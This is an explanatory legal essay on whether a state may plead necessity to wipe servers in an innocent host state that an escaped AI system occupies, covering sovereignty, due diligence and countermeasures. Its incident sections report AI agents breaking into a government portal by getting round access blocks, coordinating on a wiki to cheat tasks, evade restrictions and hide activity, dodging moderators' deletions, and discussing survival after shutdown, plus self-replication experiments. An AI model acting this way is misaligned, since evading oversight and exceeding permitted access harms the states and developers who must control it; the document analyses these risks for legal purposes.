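# Invoking necessity against a blameless host state whose servers an AI system occupies

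## What is the situation, and which rules of international law does it involve?

In international law, necessity is a plea that a state may raise when it has broken an obligation to another state. The state argues that it should not bear responsibility because the breach was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Governments have raised the plea, or something close to it, over unpaid debts, seal hunting on the high seas and an unfinished dam on the Danube. Necessity may become the most likely legal ground for a newer kind of act, in which one state disables a dangerous AI system running on servers in another state that neither caused the danger nor knew of it.

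### A hypothetical case

A developer in the origin state, D, has built an AI system and lost control of it. The system now runs on servers in the host state, H. It rented some of them through ordinary commercial accounts and broke into the rest. It is interfering with the control systems of the power grid in the acting state, A, and with the networks of A's hospitals. A's engineers have traced the traffic to data centres in H. They can disable the servers remotely by wiping the disks or corrupting the software the machines need to start. H's government did not help build the system or know it was there, and it has not agreed to A's plan to disable the servers. In one version of the case, D and A are the same state because the system escaped from a laboratory in A.

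Parts of the hypothetical case have already happened. Tsvetelina van Benthem's *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) lists several incidents from that year. In the spring, a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. In July, OpenAI agents compromised Hugging Face, a company that makes tools for AI developers. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident involving an early version of its Claude model, and later that month news came out that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government website without instructions. Van Benthem notes that these incidents have so far been between companies, or between companies and governments. The hypothetical case also involves a danger to a foreign state's essential services and a second government that is ready to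 act on that danger.

In a close parallel that does not involve AI, Lahmann (2023), in *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies*, imagines malware that causes violent pressure swings in a Norwegian gas pipeline, which will probably burst within hours. Specialists trace the data to a server near Moscow. They cannot tell who owns it, but they could destroy it remotely. Lahmann argues that if Norway pleads necessity, it need not prove that Russia was behind the malware, or even that Russia failed in a duty to stop it. Russia's role in this example is unknown, whereas H is known to be innocent, so A cannot rely on a suspicion that the host is behind the attack.

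### Sovereignty, wrongful acts and attribution

Sovereignty is a state's supreme and exclusive authority within its own territory. Servers are physical objects, so the ones in H are under H's authority. H's courts can order a company to unplug them, and H's police can seize them. A's officials can do neither without H's permission. The servers remain in H even if A's engineers can reach them by cable from abroad.

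A separate body of rules, the law of state responsibility, governs what follows when a state breaks an obligation. Its standard statement is the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), usually called the Articles on State Responsibility. The Commission is a body of legal experts that the UN General Assembly set up to codify international law and promote its development, but it cannot legislate. The Articles are not a treaty, so they bind states only to the extent that they restate customary international law, which is the general practice that states accept as law.

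The Articles carry a good deal of weight in practice. A growing number of international courts and tribunals refer to them, as the General Assembly's legal committee, the UN Sixth Committee, acknowledged in late 2025. Its summary of the debate, *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*, shows that governments are still split over whether to turn the Articles into a treaty. Supporters want legal certainty and a mechanism for settling disputes, while opponents fear that negotiation would undo a carefully balanced text. According to the UN Sixth Committee's *Resolutions and decisions adopted by the General Assembly*, the Assembly adopted a resolution on the subject on 15 December 2025 and will return to the question in 2028. The British delegate, Reisman (2025), in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, called the Articles highly influential but pointed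 out that they mix existing custom with proposals for new law, and that states still disagree about how much is custom.

Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it under international law and breaches an obligation that binds it at the time. A state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, from ministries to army units, and of people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, but not for that of private persons as such. The International Law Commission's (2007) commentary to the Articles illustrates this with the Tellini case of 1923, in which assassins killed members of an international boundary commission on Greek soil. A panel of jurists advised the League of Nations that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected reasonable measures to prevent it or to bring the criminals to justice.

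A's cyber unit is an organ of A, so whatever it does to the servers is A's conduct. The AI system is not an organ of H, nobody in H's government instructs or controls it, and the company that rents out the servers is private. The rules of attribution hardly have a place for such a system, since they cover organs, persons and groups of persons, and the Commission's commentary assumes that every act of a state involves some human being. H could still commit a wrong by omission if it knew or should have known of the system and failed to take reasonable steps (the duty of due diligence), but the case assumes that it did not. H is therefore a blameless host, meaning a host state that has committed no internationally wrongful act in connection with the system.

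### The six circumstances precluding wrongfulness

A state whose conduct conflicts with an obligation may still have an answer. The Articles recognise six grounds on which such conduct does not count as wrongful:

- **Consent** (Article 20): the other state has validly agreed to the act, and the act stays within what it agreed to.
- **Self-defence** (Article 21): the act is a lawful measure of self-defence under the UN Charter.
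- **Countermeasures** (Article 22): an injured state withholds performance of an obligation towards the state that wronged it, to make that state comply.
- **Force majeure** (Article 23): an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond the state's control makes performance materially impossible.
- **Distress** (Article 24): the person acting for the state has no other reasonable way to save their own life or the lives of people in their care.
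- **Necessity** (Article 25): the act is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril.

The Commission describes these grounds as a shield rather than a sword. They defeat a claim for breach, but the obligation stays in force, and the duty to comply returns as soon as the circumstance ends. None of them can excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, one of the few rules from which no state may depart, such as the bans on aggression, genocide and torture. H would first have to prove that A disabled the servers in breach of an obligation. The burden would then shift to A to justify itself, and the Commission remarks that often only the state making the plea fully knows the facts that might excuse it.

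### What Article 25 requires

Under Article 25, necessity "may not be invoked" unless certain conditions are met. The Commission chose this negative wording to stress that the plea is exceptional and because it worried about abuse. The wording also means that A has no plea unless it meets every condition.

The first condition requires that an essential interest be at stake, that the peril to it be both grave and imminent, and that the act be the "only way" to protect it. Which interests are essential depends on the circumstances, and the Commission declined to list them. In a 2019 statement, the Netherlands named the electricity grid, the water supply and the banking system, so A's grid should qualify. The statement is reproduced in *Plea of necessity*, a page kept by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn. A must establish the peril objectively; fear of a possible peril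 is not enough. Imminent means near in time, although a distant peril can count once it is certain and inevitable. The plea fails if A has another lawful course open to it, even one that costs more or is less convenient. The alternatives include working with other states or through international organisations, and might include a telephone call to H's government.

The second condition is that the act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the state to which A owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. The Commission requires a reasonable assessment of the competing interests, so A's own view of what matters most is not decisive. If the occupied servers also keep H's hospitals running, A may be unable to meet this condition, however real its own emergency is.

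Two bars apply in every case. A state cannot plead necessity against an obligation that excludes the plea, expressly or by implication, as certain humanitarian treaties on armed conflict do. It also cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the situation. The Commission reads the second bar as covering only "sufficiently substantial" contributions, not incidental or peripheral ones. This limit matters a great deal if the system came from a laboratory in A.

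Article 25 has judicial backing, whatever the doubts about other parts of the Articles. In 1997 the International Court of Justice decided a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros dams, in which Hungary pleaded necessity for abandoning its share of the works. The Court rejected the plea, but it held that the basic conditions in the Commission's earlier draft of the article reflect customary international law. It added that a state must meet all of the conditions and is not the sole judge of whether it has done so.

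### Does disabling the servers breach any obligation to H?

A needs to plead necessity only if its operation would otherwise breach an obligation to H. The obvious candidate is a duty to respect H's territorial sovereignty. States disagree about whether that duty is a separate rule when one state acts on another's computers through a network.

Most states that have spoken on the point think sovereignty imposes a duty by itself. In national positions collected by the CCDCOE, Norway wrote in 2021 that sovereignty is "not just a principle, but also a primary rule", and Brazil called it a standalone rule. These states disagree about how much interference amounts to a violation. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes one camp, led by France and the 55-member African Union, for which any unauthorised access to systems on a state's territory is a violation, whatever its effects.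 A second camp includes most Western states and the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential restatement by a group of experts. It looks for physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with inherently governmental functions.

The United Kingdom's *Application of international law to states' conduct in cyberspace* (2021) takes the position that the general concept of sovereignty does not yield a specific prohibition on cyber operations beyond the older rule against intervention in another state's affairs. Suella Braverman, then Attorney General, repeated the point in *International Law in Future Frontiers* (2022) and explained that an intervention is unlawful only if it is coercive. Her examples included disabling hospital computers and cutting off power to homes. Most states have not followed the British view, as an article in Lawfare notes, and the United States has carefully avoided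 taking a position, according to Kurosaki.

For A's options, the three positions lead to roughly these results (they are inferences from general statements that governments made with other operations in mind):

| What A does in H | Any unauthorised access is a breach | Breach depends on effects | UK view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters the servers and only observes | Breach | Probably no breach | No breach |
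| Stops the AI system and leaves the machines working | Breach | Doubtful | Probably no breach |
| Wipes ordinary commercial servers so that they stop working | Breach | Breach | Probably no breach |
| Disables servers on which H's hospitals depend | Breach | Breach | Probably a breach |

The third row can be disputed even on the British view. Braverman defined coercion broadly, to include depriving a state of control over matters it may decide freely. Whether to switch off a machine in H is arguably H's decision, and A would have taken that decision from H. But the sectors Braverman highlighted were energy, medical care, economic stability and elections, and a rack of rented servers has little in common with any of them.

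On the UK view, A would breach no obligation by wiping commercial servers in H, so it would not need Article 25 and would not have to show that the peril was imminent, that it had no other way to meet it, or that it had not helped to create it. H would then have less protection than it has against a plea of necessity, which is strange given how carefully the Commission confined the plea. A state that adopts the UK view also lacks a clear basis for calling the same treatment of its own machines unlawful. Kurosaki makes this argument about AI infrastructure and sees customary law moving towards the view that any unauthorised access is a breach, but concedes that custom does not form by majority vote and needs consistent practice among the states whose interests it specially affects. With Britain opposed and the United States uncommitted, the question is still open. But on either of the two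 views that treat sovereignty as a rule, wiping the servers breaches an obligation to H, and A needs a ground that precludes wrongfulness.

H has broken no obligation to A and has not given up any of its rights by act or omission. But the machines are in H, and A cannot disable them without overriding H's authority over its own territory. Because it has no complaint against H, A's whole case has to rest on the danger to its own grid and hospitals.

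## When does a host state count as blameless?

Whether H is blameless depends on what H has done, so H can lose that status even if the servers and the danger stay the same. H would be at fault if the AI system's conduct counted as H's own. It would also be at fault if it failed to take reasonable steps against a system that had nothing to do with its government. The second kind of fault will usually be easier for A to prove.

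### When the system's conduct is the host's own

Article 4 attributes to a state whatever its organs do in their official capacity. The International Law Commission reads "organ" widely enough to include courts, provincial governments, town councils and junior officials, even when their work is commercial. If a city authority in H ran the AI system for its own purposes, H could not avoid attribution by showing that the central government knew nothing about it. Nor could H rely on having forbidden the attack, because Article 7 attributes an organ's official conduct to the state even when the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a military cyber officer who uses official equipment, without authorisation, to disable another state's power grid.

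The answer is less certain if an AI system takes the officer's place. In the EJIL: Talk! post on AI and sovereignty, van Benthem asks what happens if a state's defensive AI model attacks another state without the knowledge of the people who deployed it. The sensible answer is to treat the model as the ministry's equipment and the attack as the ministry's conduct, since a state could otherwise escape responsibility by automating its operations. But neither Article 7 nor the other rules of attribution provide for software. Chen and colleagues also warn that automated systems obscure the human agency on which state responsibility traditionally rests.

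A host state can own the data centre and still count as blameless. The Commission treats a state-owned company as separate from the state unless the company exercises public powers or the state uses its ownership to bring about a particular result. Neither exception applies when a publicly owned hosting company rents machines to a customer it knows nothing about.

Under Article 8, a private person's conduct is attributed to a state if the person carried out the harmful conduct on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) refused to attribute all the acts of the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua, to the United States, which had financed and supported them. The court required "effective control" of the particular operations. In 1999 the appeals chamber of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test, "overall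 control", for organised armed groups. Under that test, the state must have helped to plan and supervise the group's operations as well as paying for and equipping it. According to Chen and colleagues, most courts and scholars keep to effective control, and it is too early to claim a looser rule for cyber operations. They add that loosely connected hackers may lack the structure that the overall control test requires. Copies of an AI system scattered over rented servers would fit that test even less well.

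If H's intelligence service discovers the system and tells its operators which of A's substations to attack, their conduct becomes H's. The conduct does not become H's if the service merely watches and keeps quiet, because harbouring, tolerating or even funding hackers is not enough under Article 8. H could also take on responsibility afterwards under Article 11, by acknowledging the conduct and adopting it as its own. Chen and colleagues mention a suggestion that a state may do this by using its cyber capabilities to shield a private operation from attempts to stop it. But H would not adopt the system's conduct merely by repelling A's engineers. A state that throws foreign intruders off its networks is protecting its territory, and adoption has to be clear, explicit and at the highest level of government.

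Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says more flatly that the actions of AI agents are not directly attributable to a state. That is too broad for an agent that a ministry deploys, but it is a fair starting point for a system that escaped from a laboratory and that nobody in H's government runs or instructs. To show that H is at fault, A will have to look at what H failed to do.

### The Corfu Channel case

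The leading authority on such failures is the Corfu Channel case. On 22 October 1946, two British cruisers and two destroyers sailed through the North Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters. Mines badly damaged both destroyers and killed 44 sailors. Three weeks later, British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines in the same channel. Britain argued that Albania had laid the mines, or that Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance, or at least that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge.

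In the ICJ's *Judgment of 9 April 1949*, Britain succeeded only with its last argument, that Albania knew about the mines and failed to warn ships. Britain had offered no evidence that Albania laid the mines itself. Its evidence of connivance came mainly from a witness who had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav minesweepers, and the Court wanted more certainty for so grave a charge. The Court never found out who laid the minefield, but it held Albania responsible because every state has an obligation not to "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that infringe the rights of other states. Albania therefore should have notified shipping of the mines and warned the approaching warships. It had almost two hours to warn them, since its lookouts reported the ships at about 13.00 and the first explosion came at 14.53.

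The Court did not presume that Albania knew. A state's control over its territory does not prove that it knew, or ought to have known, of an unlawful act there, and it does not shift the burden of proof. But the state may have to give an explanation, and it cannot simply reply that it did not know what happened. Up to a point, it must say how it used its own means of finding out. The victim, which cannot investigate on the other state's territory, may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt.

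Britain had much evidence of this kind. Albania kept a close watch on the channel and had fired towards British cruisers there in May. Once it knew of the minefield, it protested about the British ships but not about the minelaying, and it opened no inquiry, whereas Greece appointed a commission at once. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and experts estimated that laying the mines had taken two to two and a half hours. When the experts ran a test on a moonless night, observers on the coast saw and heard a small motor ship sailing without lights. The Court concluded that Albania must have known about the minelaying.

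The reasoning applies to H in that A does not have to establish who built the AI system or who controls it now, just as Britain did not have to identify the minelayers. Proving that H knew will be harder, because a rented server's activity can't be seen from a hilltop as minelaying can, and a rogue system that pays its bills may look like any other customer. A would need different evidence, for instance that H's security service already monitored the data centre, or that H's police received a complaint about the machines and closed the file. H would come close to repeating Albania's conduct if it protested about A's probing of its networks but showed no interest in the system A was looking for.

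### Must the host actually know?

The Court did not need to decide whether a state is also responsible for what it should have known, because it found that Albania did know. Its statement of the duty contains the word "knowingly", but its discussion of proof also mentions what a state "ought to have known". Governments have since read the duty both ways. Under the wider reading, which lawyers call constructive knowledge, a state cannot rely on its ignorance if it would have known had it behaved reasonably.

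The national positions in the CCDCOE's *Due diligence* differ on whether a state must actually know of the activity for the duty to apply. Austria, Costa Rica and the Czech Republic extend the duty to a state that should have been aware of it. Australia refers to a state that "is aware" of the activity, Canada to one that "has knowledge" of it, and China keeps the word "knowingly". The African Union's 2024 position can support either reading. One paragraph covers acts that a state "knows or should have known" about, while the next applies the duty only if the state has knowledge, and then refers to whether it "knows or has reason to know".

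Even on the wider reading, H does not have to search every server on its territory. Austria rejects a duty to monitor infrastructure at all times, the Czech Republic rejects preventive monitoring of all activity, and Costa Rica asks for a reasonable degree of vigilance without general monitoring. The African Union would judge each case by the information, technical means and money available to the state. So H should have known about the system only if there was something for it to notice. A published security alert listing the addresses of the occupied machines would probably be enough, and a series of complaints to H's national cyber-incident team might be too. The system's presence for a long time would not be enough by itself.

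The hosting company's staff are private persons, so H's government does not know about strange traffic merely because an engineer there notices it. But if the engineer reports the traffic to a public authority, H could hardly claim ignorance on the ground that one of its agencies never opened the report.

### Does the duty bind states in cyberspace?

All this assumes that due diligence is a legal obligation for harm done through computers. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts wrote that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts carried out by digital means, but listed this as a voluntary norm. According to the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2023), one of the main points of contention among states is whether due diligence is only an expectation or an obligation with legal consequences.

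The CCDCOE considers the duty binding and counts twelve states in support, including Australia, France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Its collection also includes similar positions from Austria, Costa Rica and the African Union. But the CCDCOE lists Canada, Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom as having treated due diligence in cyberspace as a voluntary norm. In its 2020 statement, also in the collection, Israel accepted that the concept seems useful in fields such as environmental law but described the cyber version as non-binding.

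Kenny (2023) makes the fullest case against a binding rule. He argues that the ICJ has never treated due diligence as an obligation in its own right, only as a standard of care within some other rule. He reads Corfu Channel as a case about the right of innocent passage. In a later dispute over pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the obligation came from a treaty and from environmental law. When the Court found a duty to prevent genocide in the Genocide Convention, it cautioned that it was not establishing a general doctrine for other duties of prevention. Kenny adds that states agreed by consensus in the UN to call the cyber norm voluntary, and that their practice is too limited to have created a customary rule.

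That last argument has some force, since there are few public examples of a state holding another to such a duty over a cyber operation. The reading of Corfu Channel is less convincing, because the Court listed the freedom of maritime communication and the duty not to allow harmful use of territory as separate principles, and described the second as every state's obligation. The African Union and Austria have also endorsed a binding duty since Kenny wrote, both in 2024.

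Coco and de Souza Dias argue in *‘Cyber Due Diligence’* that states owe a patchwork of protective obligations online. They object to lawyers treating the question as all-or-nothing, as if states owed no care there unless they had agreed to a special cyber rule. One possible obligation is a duty to prevent significant cross-border harm, which Costa Rica applies to harm through computers whether or not the activity that causes it is lawful. This duty would suit the AI case well because it depends on harm. The UN norm concerns "internationally wrongful acts", which strictly speaking only states and similar bodies can commit, so a system acting for no state might fall outside its wording. Several states set a threshold for harm, but interference with A's hospitals and power grid should cross it, since the Czech Republic gives damage to health care and critical infrastructure as examples.

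If due diligence is not a binding duty, H can ignore the system on its servers, even after A has told H about it, and commit no wrong unless it breaks some other rule. H is then legally blameless, so A cannot take countermeasures against it, and necessity becomes A's obvious plea. When governments reject the duty in order to limit their own exposure, they therefore increase the number of hosts against which another state might invoke necessity.

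### Five kinds of host

The table sets out five situations H might be in. In each, the system's conduct is not attributable to H and the harm to A is serious. The results follow from the positions above, and no court has applied them to an AI system.

| Host | Duty binds and covers what H should have known | Duty binds only if H actually knows | Duty is voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant, with no reason to know | No wrong | No wrong | No wrong |
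| Should have known | Wrong, if reasonable steps were available | No wrong | No wrong |
| Informed and acting | No wrong | No wrong | No wrong |
| Informed but unable | Usually no wrong | Usually no wrong | No wrong |
| Informed and unwilling | Wrong | Wrong | No wrong |

The host in the hypothetical case does not know its servers are occupied, and it is blameless on every view. A host that should have known is the hardest to classify. To show that H was at fault, A must prove what H overlooked, why a reasonable government would have noticed, and what H could then have done. Costa Rica also requires that the harm has happened. A may be unable to gather that proof while its hospitals are losing their networks, and acting on a guess about H's negligence is risky because the guess may be wrong.

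A host that knows about the system and is working to stop it has done what the duty requires, even if it fails, because states that accept the duty describe it as an obligation of conduct rather than of result. H might order the hosting company to disconnect the machines, and the system might then reappear in another data centre. H remains blameless while A's grid keeps failing, provided it took the steps that a reasonable state in its position would take. A and H may disagree in good faith about how quickly H should act. H's police may need a court order before they enter the premises, and Austria insists that a state cannot use due diligence as an excuse to infringe human rights.

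A host state may also be blameless because it was unable to act. Australia limits the duty to a state that has the ability to end the harmful activity. Canada would not expect much of a state with limited technical capabilities that failed to detect the activity, though it would expect a response once the state knew. A poor state still has some duties, however. Austria applies the standard of an average "good government", which must put a minimum of digital infrastructure and capacity in place beforehand and must at the very least tell the injured state what it knows. A host without specialists can still pass on the customer's records or ask for help, and if it refuses to do either, it starts to look unwilling.

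The unwilling host is at fault on any view that makes the duty binding. Austria gives an example that fits H with little change. A criminal group in one state encrypts the files of another state's foreign ministry and demands a ransom. The victim state traces the activity to the first state, cannot attribute it to that state's government, and notifies the government. The government already knows of the group but rejects the allegation and refuses to investigate. In Austria's view, this refusal breaches the duty. A may then be able to use countermeasures, which Denmark expressly mentions as a possible response to such a breach. The Czech Republic refers more generally to a response under the law of state responsibility.

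### What a warning changes

If H is unaware of the AI system on its servers, a warning from A can inform it within minutes. The warning leaves little to argue about what H should have noticed, and it gives H a reason to use powers it had no cause to use before. The warning does not by itself put H in the wrong. Whether H is acting, unable or unwilling then depends on what it does next.

Much depends on what the message contains. "There is a dangerous AI in your country" gives H almost nothing to act on, whereas a list of addresses, times and traffic samples lets H find the machines and check the claim. H may reasonably want to check, since A could be mistaken or looking for an excuse to enter H's networks, but the greater the danger, the less time H can take. Albania had less than two hours between the sighting of the British ships and the first explosion, and the ICJ thought that was enough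 time for a warning by signal or boat. Finding and disconnecting machines in a large data centre is a bigger task, so two hours is not a fixed deadline for H.

The message must also reach someone who can act on it. A note in an unattended inbox might technically inform H's government, but it would be weak evidence that H was unwilling. (Whether A must contact H before it pleads necessity is a separate question from whether H is at fault.)

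H can also end its breach by disconnecting the machines after first refusing, although it remains responsible for the harm its delay caused. A legal ground that was available to A at midnight may therefore no longer be available by morning.

### How long can a state be unaware?

Two incidents from 2026 bear on whether a host could realistically be unaware of an AI system on its servers. The first involved DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. According to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, the site had seen only about 20 edits in the previous decade. AI agents began posting lists of links there on 24 May, according to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison. A moderator noticed on 2 June and began removing what looked like spam. On 16 June the activity rose sharply, with about 13,000 edits in a week. When the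 agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning with "ZZZ". The activity stopped on 22 June, except for a final burst on 1 and 2 July.

The public learned of this on 4 September from Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026). Researchers had found more than 15,000 edits in which agents shared ways to cheat on tasks, get round OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. About half of the users had names that suggested a link to OpenAI. According to Reuters' sources, OpenAI had known for some weeks. The company disputed the word "hacking", according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*, and anyone could in fact edit the site. Within days, volunteers were finding more sites where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing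 rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

In the second incident, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026) that the agent met blocks on the information it was looking for and found a way round them. It reached non-public files and wrote files to the internal server. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

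OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach happened. The notice was an email to a generic disclosures address, according to *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI’s Australia incident* (Hashim, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive had met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, and another executive met senior officials on 14 September, but apparently neither raised the matter. Albanese made it public on 23 September. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reported that OpenAI later apologised and said it had wanted to investigate before giving a full account. The breaches also affected a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and Victoria's health department.

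The Australian case is the stronger evidence that a host state can be unaware of an intruder. If a wealthy state with capable security agencies can miss one on its own portal for almost three months, H can plausibly miss one on a private company's rented machines. The German case is less direct evidence. A volunteer moderator saw the edits within ten days but took them for spam, and Reuters mentions no German authority that knew of them before September. Both cases also suggest that a host may depend on D, or on a company in D, for its first warning. In the Australian case, the developer knew before the government did.

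However, both states were victims of AI agents operating from elsewhere, not hosts in the sense that matters here. According to server logs, about 98.5 per cent of the agents' edits on DseWiki came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. The agents were running there and only their messages were on the German site, so wiping the site would have removed the messages but left the agents running. In Australia the agent wrote files to a government server, but none of these accounts describes it as running there.

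### Can an AI system run itself on foreign servers?

To occupy H's servers as the hypothetical system does, a model would need a copy of its weights, the very large files of numbers that determine how it behaves. It would also need machines powerful enough to run them, a way to install itself, and a way to pay for the machines or hide its use of them. It would then have to survive attempts to remove it.

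There is evidence for several of these steps, but not for the whole sequence outside a laboratory. In controlled experiments since late 2024, models with freely downloadable weights have copied themselves to another machine and started the copy, using tools and access that the researchers supplied. The incidents of 2026 show that agents can break into outside systems without anyone telling them to. Reuters reported that the intrusion at Hugging Face went undetected for more than a week, and that agents on DseWiki discussed how to preserve their communications after a shutdown. Anthropic's agents compromised the infrastructure of at least three organisations, according to Smalley and Greig.

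Starting a copy in a prepared test falls far short of keeping one running for weeks on machines whose owners want it gone. The accounts of the German and Australian incidents do not describe a model taking its own weights abroad. The hypothetical case therefore goes beyond these incidents, but it combines abilities that experiments and incidents have already shown separately. A would still have to establish that the system runs in H. If H's machines only relay commands from elsewhere, disabling them may interrupt the attack without stopping the system.

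### Is lax regulation itself a breach?

A might argue that H was never blameless, because it let data centres rent computing power to anyone and passed no laws on dangerous AI. Just Security's article holds that international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care when they allow people to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory, and that this duty covers harm from malfunctions as well as misuse. But it also notes that responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm, and harm from an agent's unpredictable behaviour may not be foreseeable.

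In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They derive this duty from the human right to life together with the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law. Under that principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible harm. If they are right, a state with no such regulation is in breach before any system escapes.

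A claim against H on this basis would be weak. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the exact legal form of the precautionary principle is disputed. Their argument concerns the development of AI that could threaten humanity, so it applies more naturally to the state where a developer works than to one where a company rents out servers. It would also be hard to show that better regulation in H would have kept this particular system out, especially out of the machines it broke into.

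Weak oversight of data centres gives A a somewhat better argument. Austria expects a minimum of government capacity, and Costa Rica expects basic protective measures, such as cybercrime laws, a computer emergency team and a national contact point. A host that could afford these but had none of them might be in breach on the Austrian or Costa Rican view. But these modest requirements do not include inspecting every customer's workload or licensing every large model, and many states that meet them would still not know that an AI system was renting servers from a local company.

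Poor regulation is more likely to matter as evidence about one of the five hosts. If H ignored repeated reports that its hosting companies rented machines to criminals, A could more easily show that H should have known. If H chose not to give any authority the power to disconnect a server, its later claim that it could not act would be less persuasive. Treating poor regulation as a wrong in itself would put a large share of the world's states at fault before anything had happened on their territory, and would open them to countermeasures over a system they had never heard of.

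## Why do countermeasures and other legal grounds fail against a blameless host?

Governments responding to a hostile cyber operation usually look first to countermeasures or self-defence. Arimatsu and Schmitt (2021) explain in *The Plea of Necessity* that countermeasures are appealing because they can make it lawful for the victim to "hack back" into another state's territory. A wants to do much the same in H. But a state can take countermeasures only against a state that has wronged it, and H has committed no wrong.

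### What a countermeasure is for

Article 49 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) allows an injured state to take countermeasures only against the state responsible for the wrong, and only to make that state stop the wrong and repair the harm. Under the commentary, countermeasures may be used as an inducement but not as punishment. In an air-routes dispute discussed there, France refused to let Pan Am, an American airline, switch aircraft in London on flights from the west coast of the United States. The United States responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles, which gave France a reason to change its position. An arbitral tribunal held that the suspension was not clearly disproportionate, even though it hit the French carriers rather harder than France's refusal had hit Pan Am.

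A has nothing similar to ask of H, which is not attacking the power grid and owes A no compensation. Wiping the disks would stop the AI system but would not bring any state back into compliance with the law. In the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case, the ICJ's first requirement was that a countermeasure respond to an earlier wrongful act and target the state that committed it.

If H later came to be at fault, A's countermeasures would still have to meet several conditions. Article 51 requires them to be commensurate with the injury A has suffered. Hungary had broken its treaty by abandoning the works on the Danube, but the ICJ held that Czechoslovakia still acted unlawfully when it diverted the river, because it deprived Hungary of a fair share of the water. Arimatsu and Schmitt point out that this test compares the response with the harm done, not with the action needed to end the hostile operation.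 A might therefore have to hold back even if it could stop the system, if the shutdown would harm H far more than the system had harmed A. A must also choose reversible measures as far as possible, which favours suspending the machines over wiping them. It may not use force as a countermeasure or infringe fundamental human rights.

Article 52 also requires A to call on H to comply, announce any decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. In urgent cases A may skip the announcement and the offer, but not the call to comply. For this exception, the Commission had in mind steps such as freezing a wrongdoer's assets before it can move them out of the injured state's banks. Disabling machines in a foreign data centre goes well beyond that, although failing hospital networks are a stronger reason to act quickly than the risk that assets will be moved.

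### Why a wrong by the origin state does not help

A may have a much better complaint against D. Druzin and colleagues argue that a state is responsible if it fails to address a threat to life that arises on its territory and causes harm abroad. They draw on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' reasoning about cross-border environmental damage and extend the argument to an AI system that has escaped human control. If D breached an obligation to A by neglecting to supervise the laboratory, A could take countermeasures against D. It might freeze D's assets or suspend a trade agreement until D handed over technical information about the system. It might even disable computers in D.

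But the servers are in H, and A owes H a duty to respect its territory. A cannot justify breaching that duty as a countermeasure, because Article 49 limits countermeasures to obligations that A owes to the responsible state. An arbitral tribunal applied the same principle in 1930 in the Cysne case, between Portugal and Germany. It accepted that reprisals may incidentally affect the nationals of an innocent state, but held that a state may direct them only against the state that provoked them, so Germany had no defence against Portugal's claim. The case concerned armed reprisals, which the law now treats separately, but the Commission applies the principle to countermeasures too.

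Whether H can complain depends on whether A has broken an obligation to H or merely caused it a loss. If A suspends its trade agreement with D and a company in H goes bankrupt as a result, H has no claim, because the agreement gave it no rights. But if A disables machines in H, it overrides a right that belongs to H. Schaller, in *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, points out that a cyber operation may be lawful against one state and still breach an obligation to another, and that the risk is high because countries share so much digital infrastructure. Schaller's example is a state that shuts down foreign infrastructure on which a whole region depends for its communications. The harm to other states in that example is a side effect, whereas in the hypothetical case the harm in H is the purpose of the operation.

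Pressure on D may achieve little in any event, because D has lost control of the system and may be unable to shut it down. If D and A are the same state, A has no other state to pressure.

Asking an ally to take countermeasures would not solve A's problem, because the ally would also need a responsible state as its target, and H is not responsible. States also disagree about whether one state may take countermeasures on behalf of another. According to Arimatsu and Schmitt, Estonia has said that it may and France that it may not. Article 54 leaves the question open.

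### Acting on a mistaken belief about the host

Suppose A warns H, hears nothing for six hours and concludes that H is unwilling to help. A disables the servers and calls this a countermeasure, then learns that its message went to an unmonitored address. H was blameless throughout, and A's honest belief does not change that. According to the International Law Commission, a state that takes countermeasures on its own assessment of the situation does so "at its own risk". If the assessment is wrong, the state may have to answer for its own wrongful conduct.

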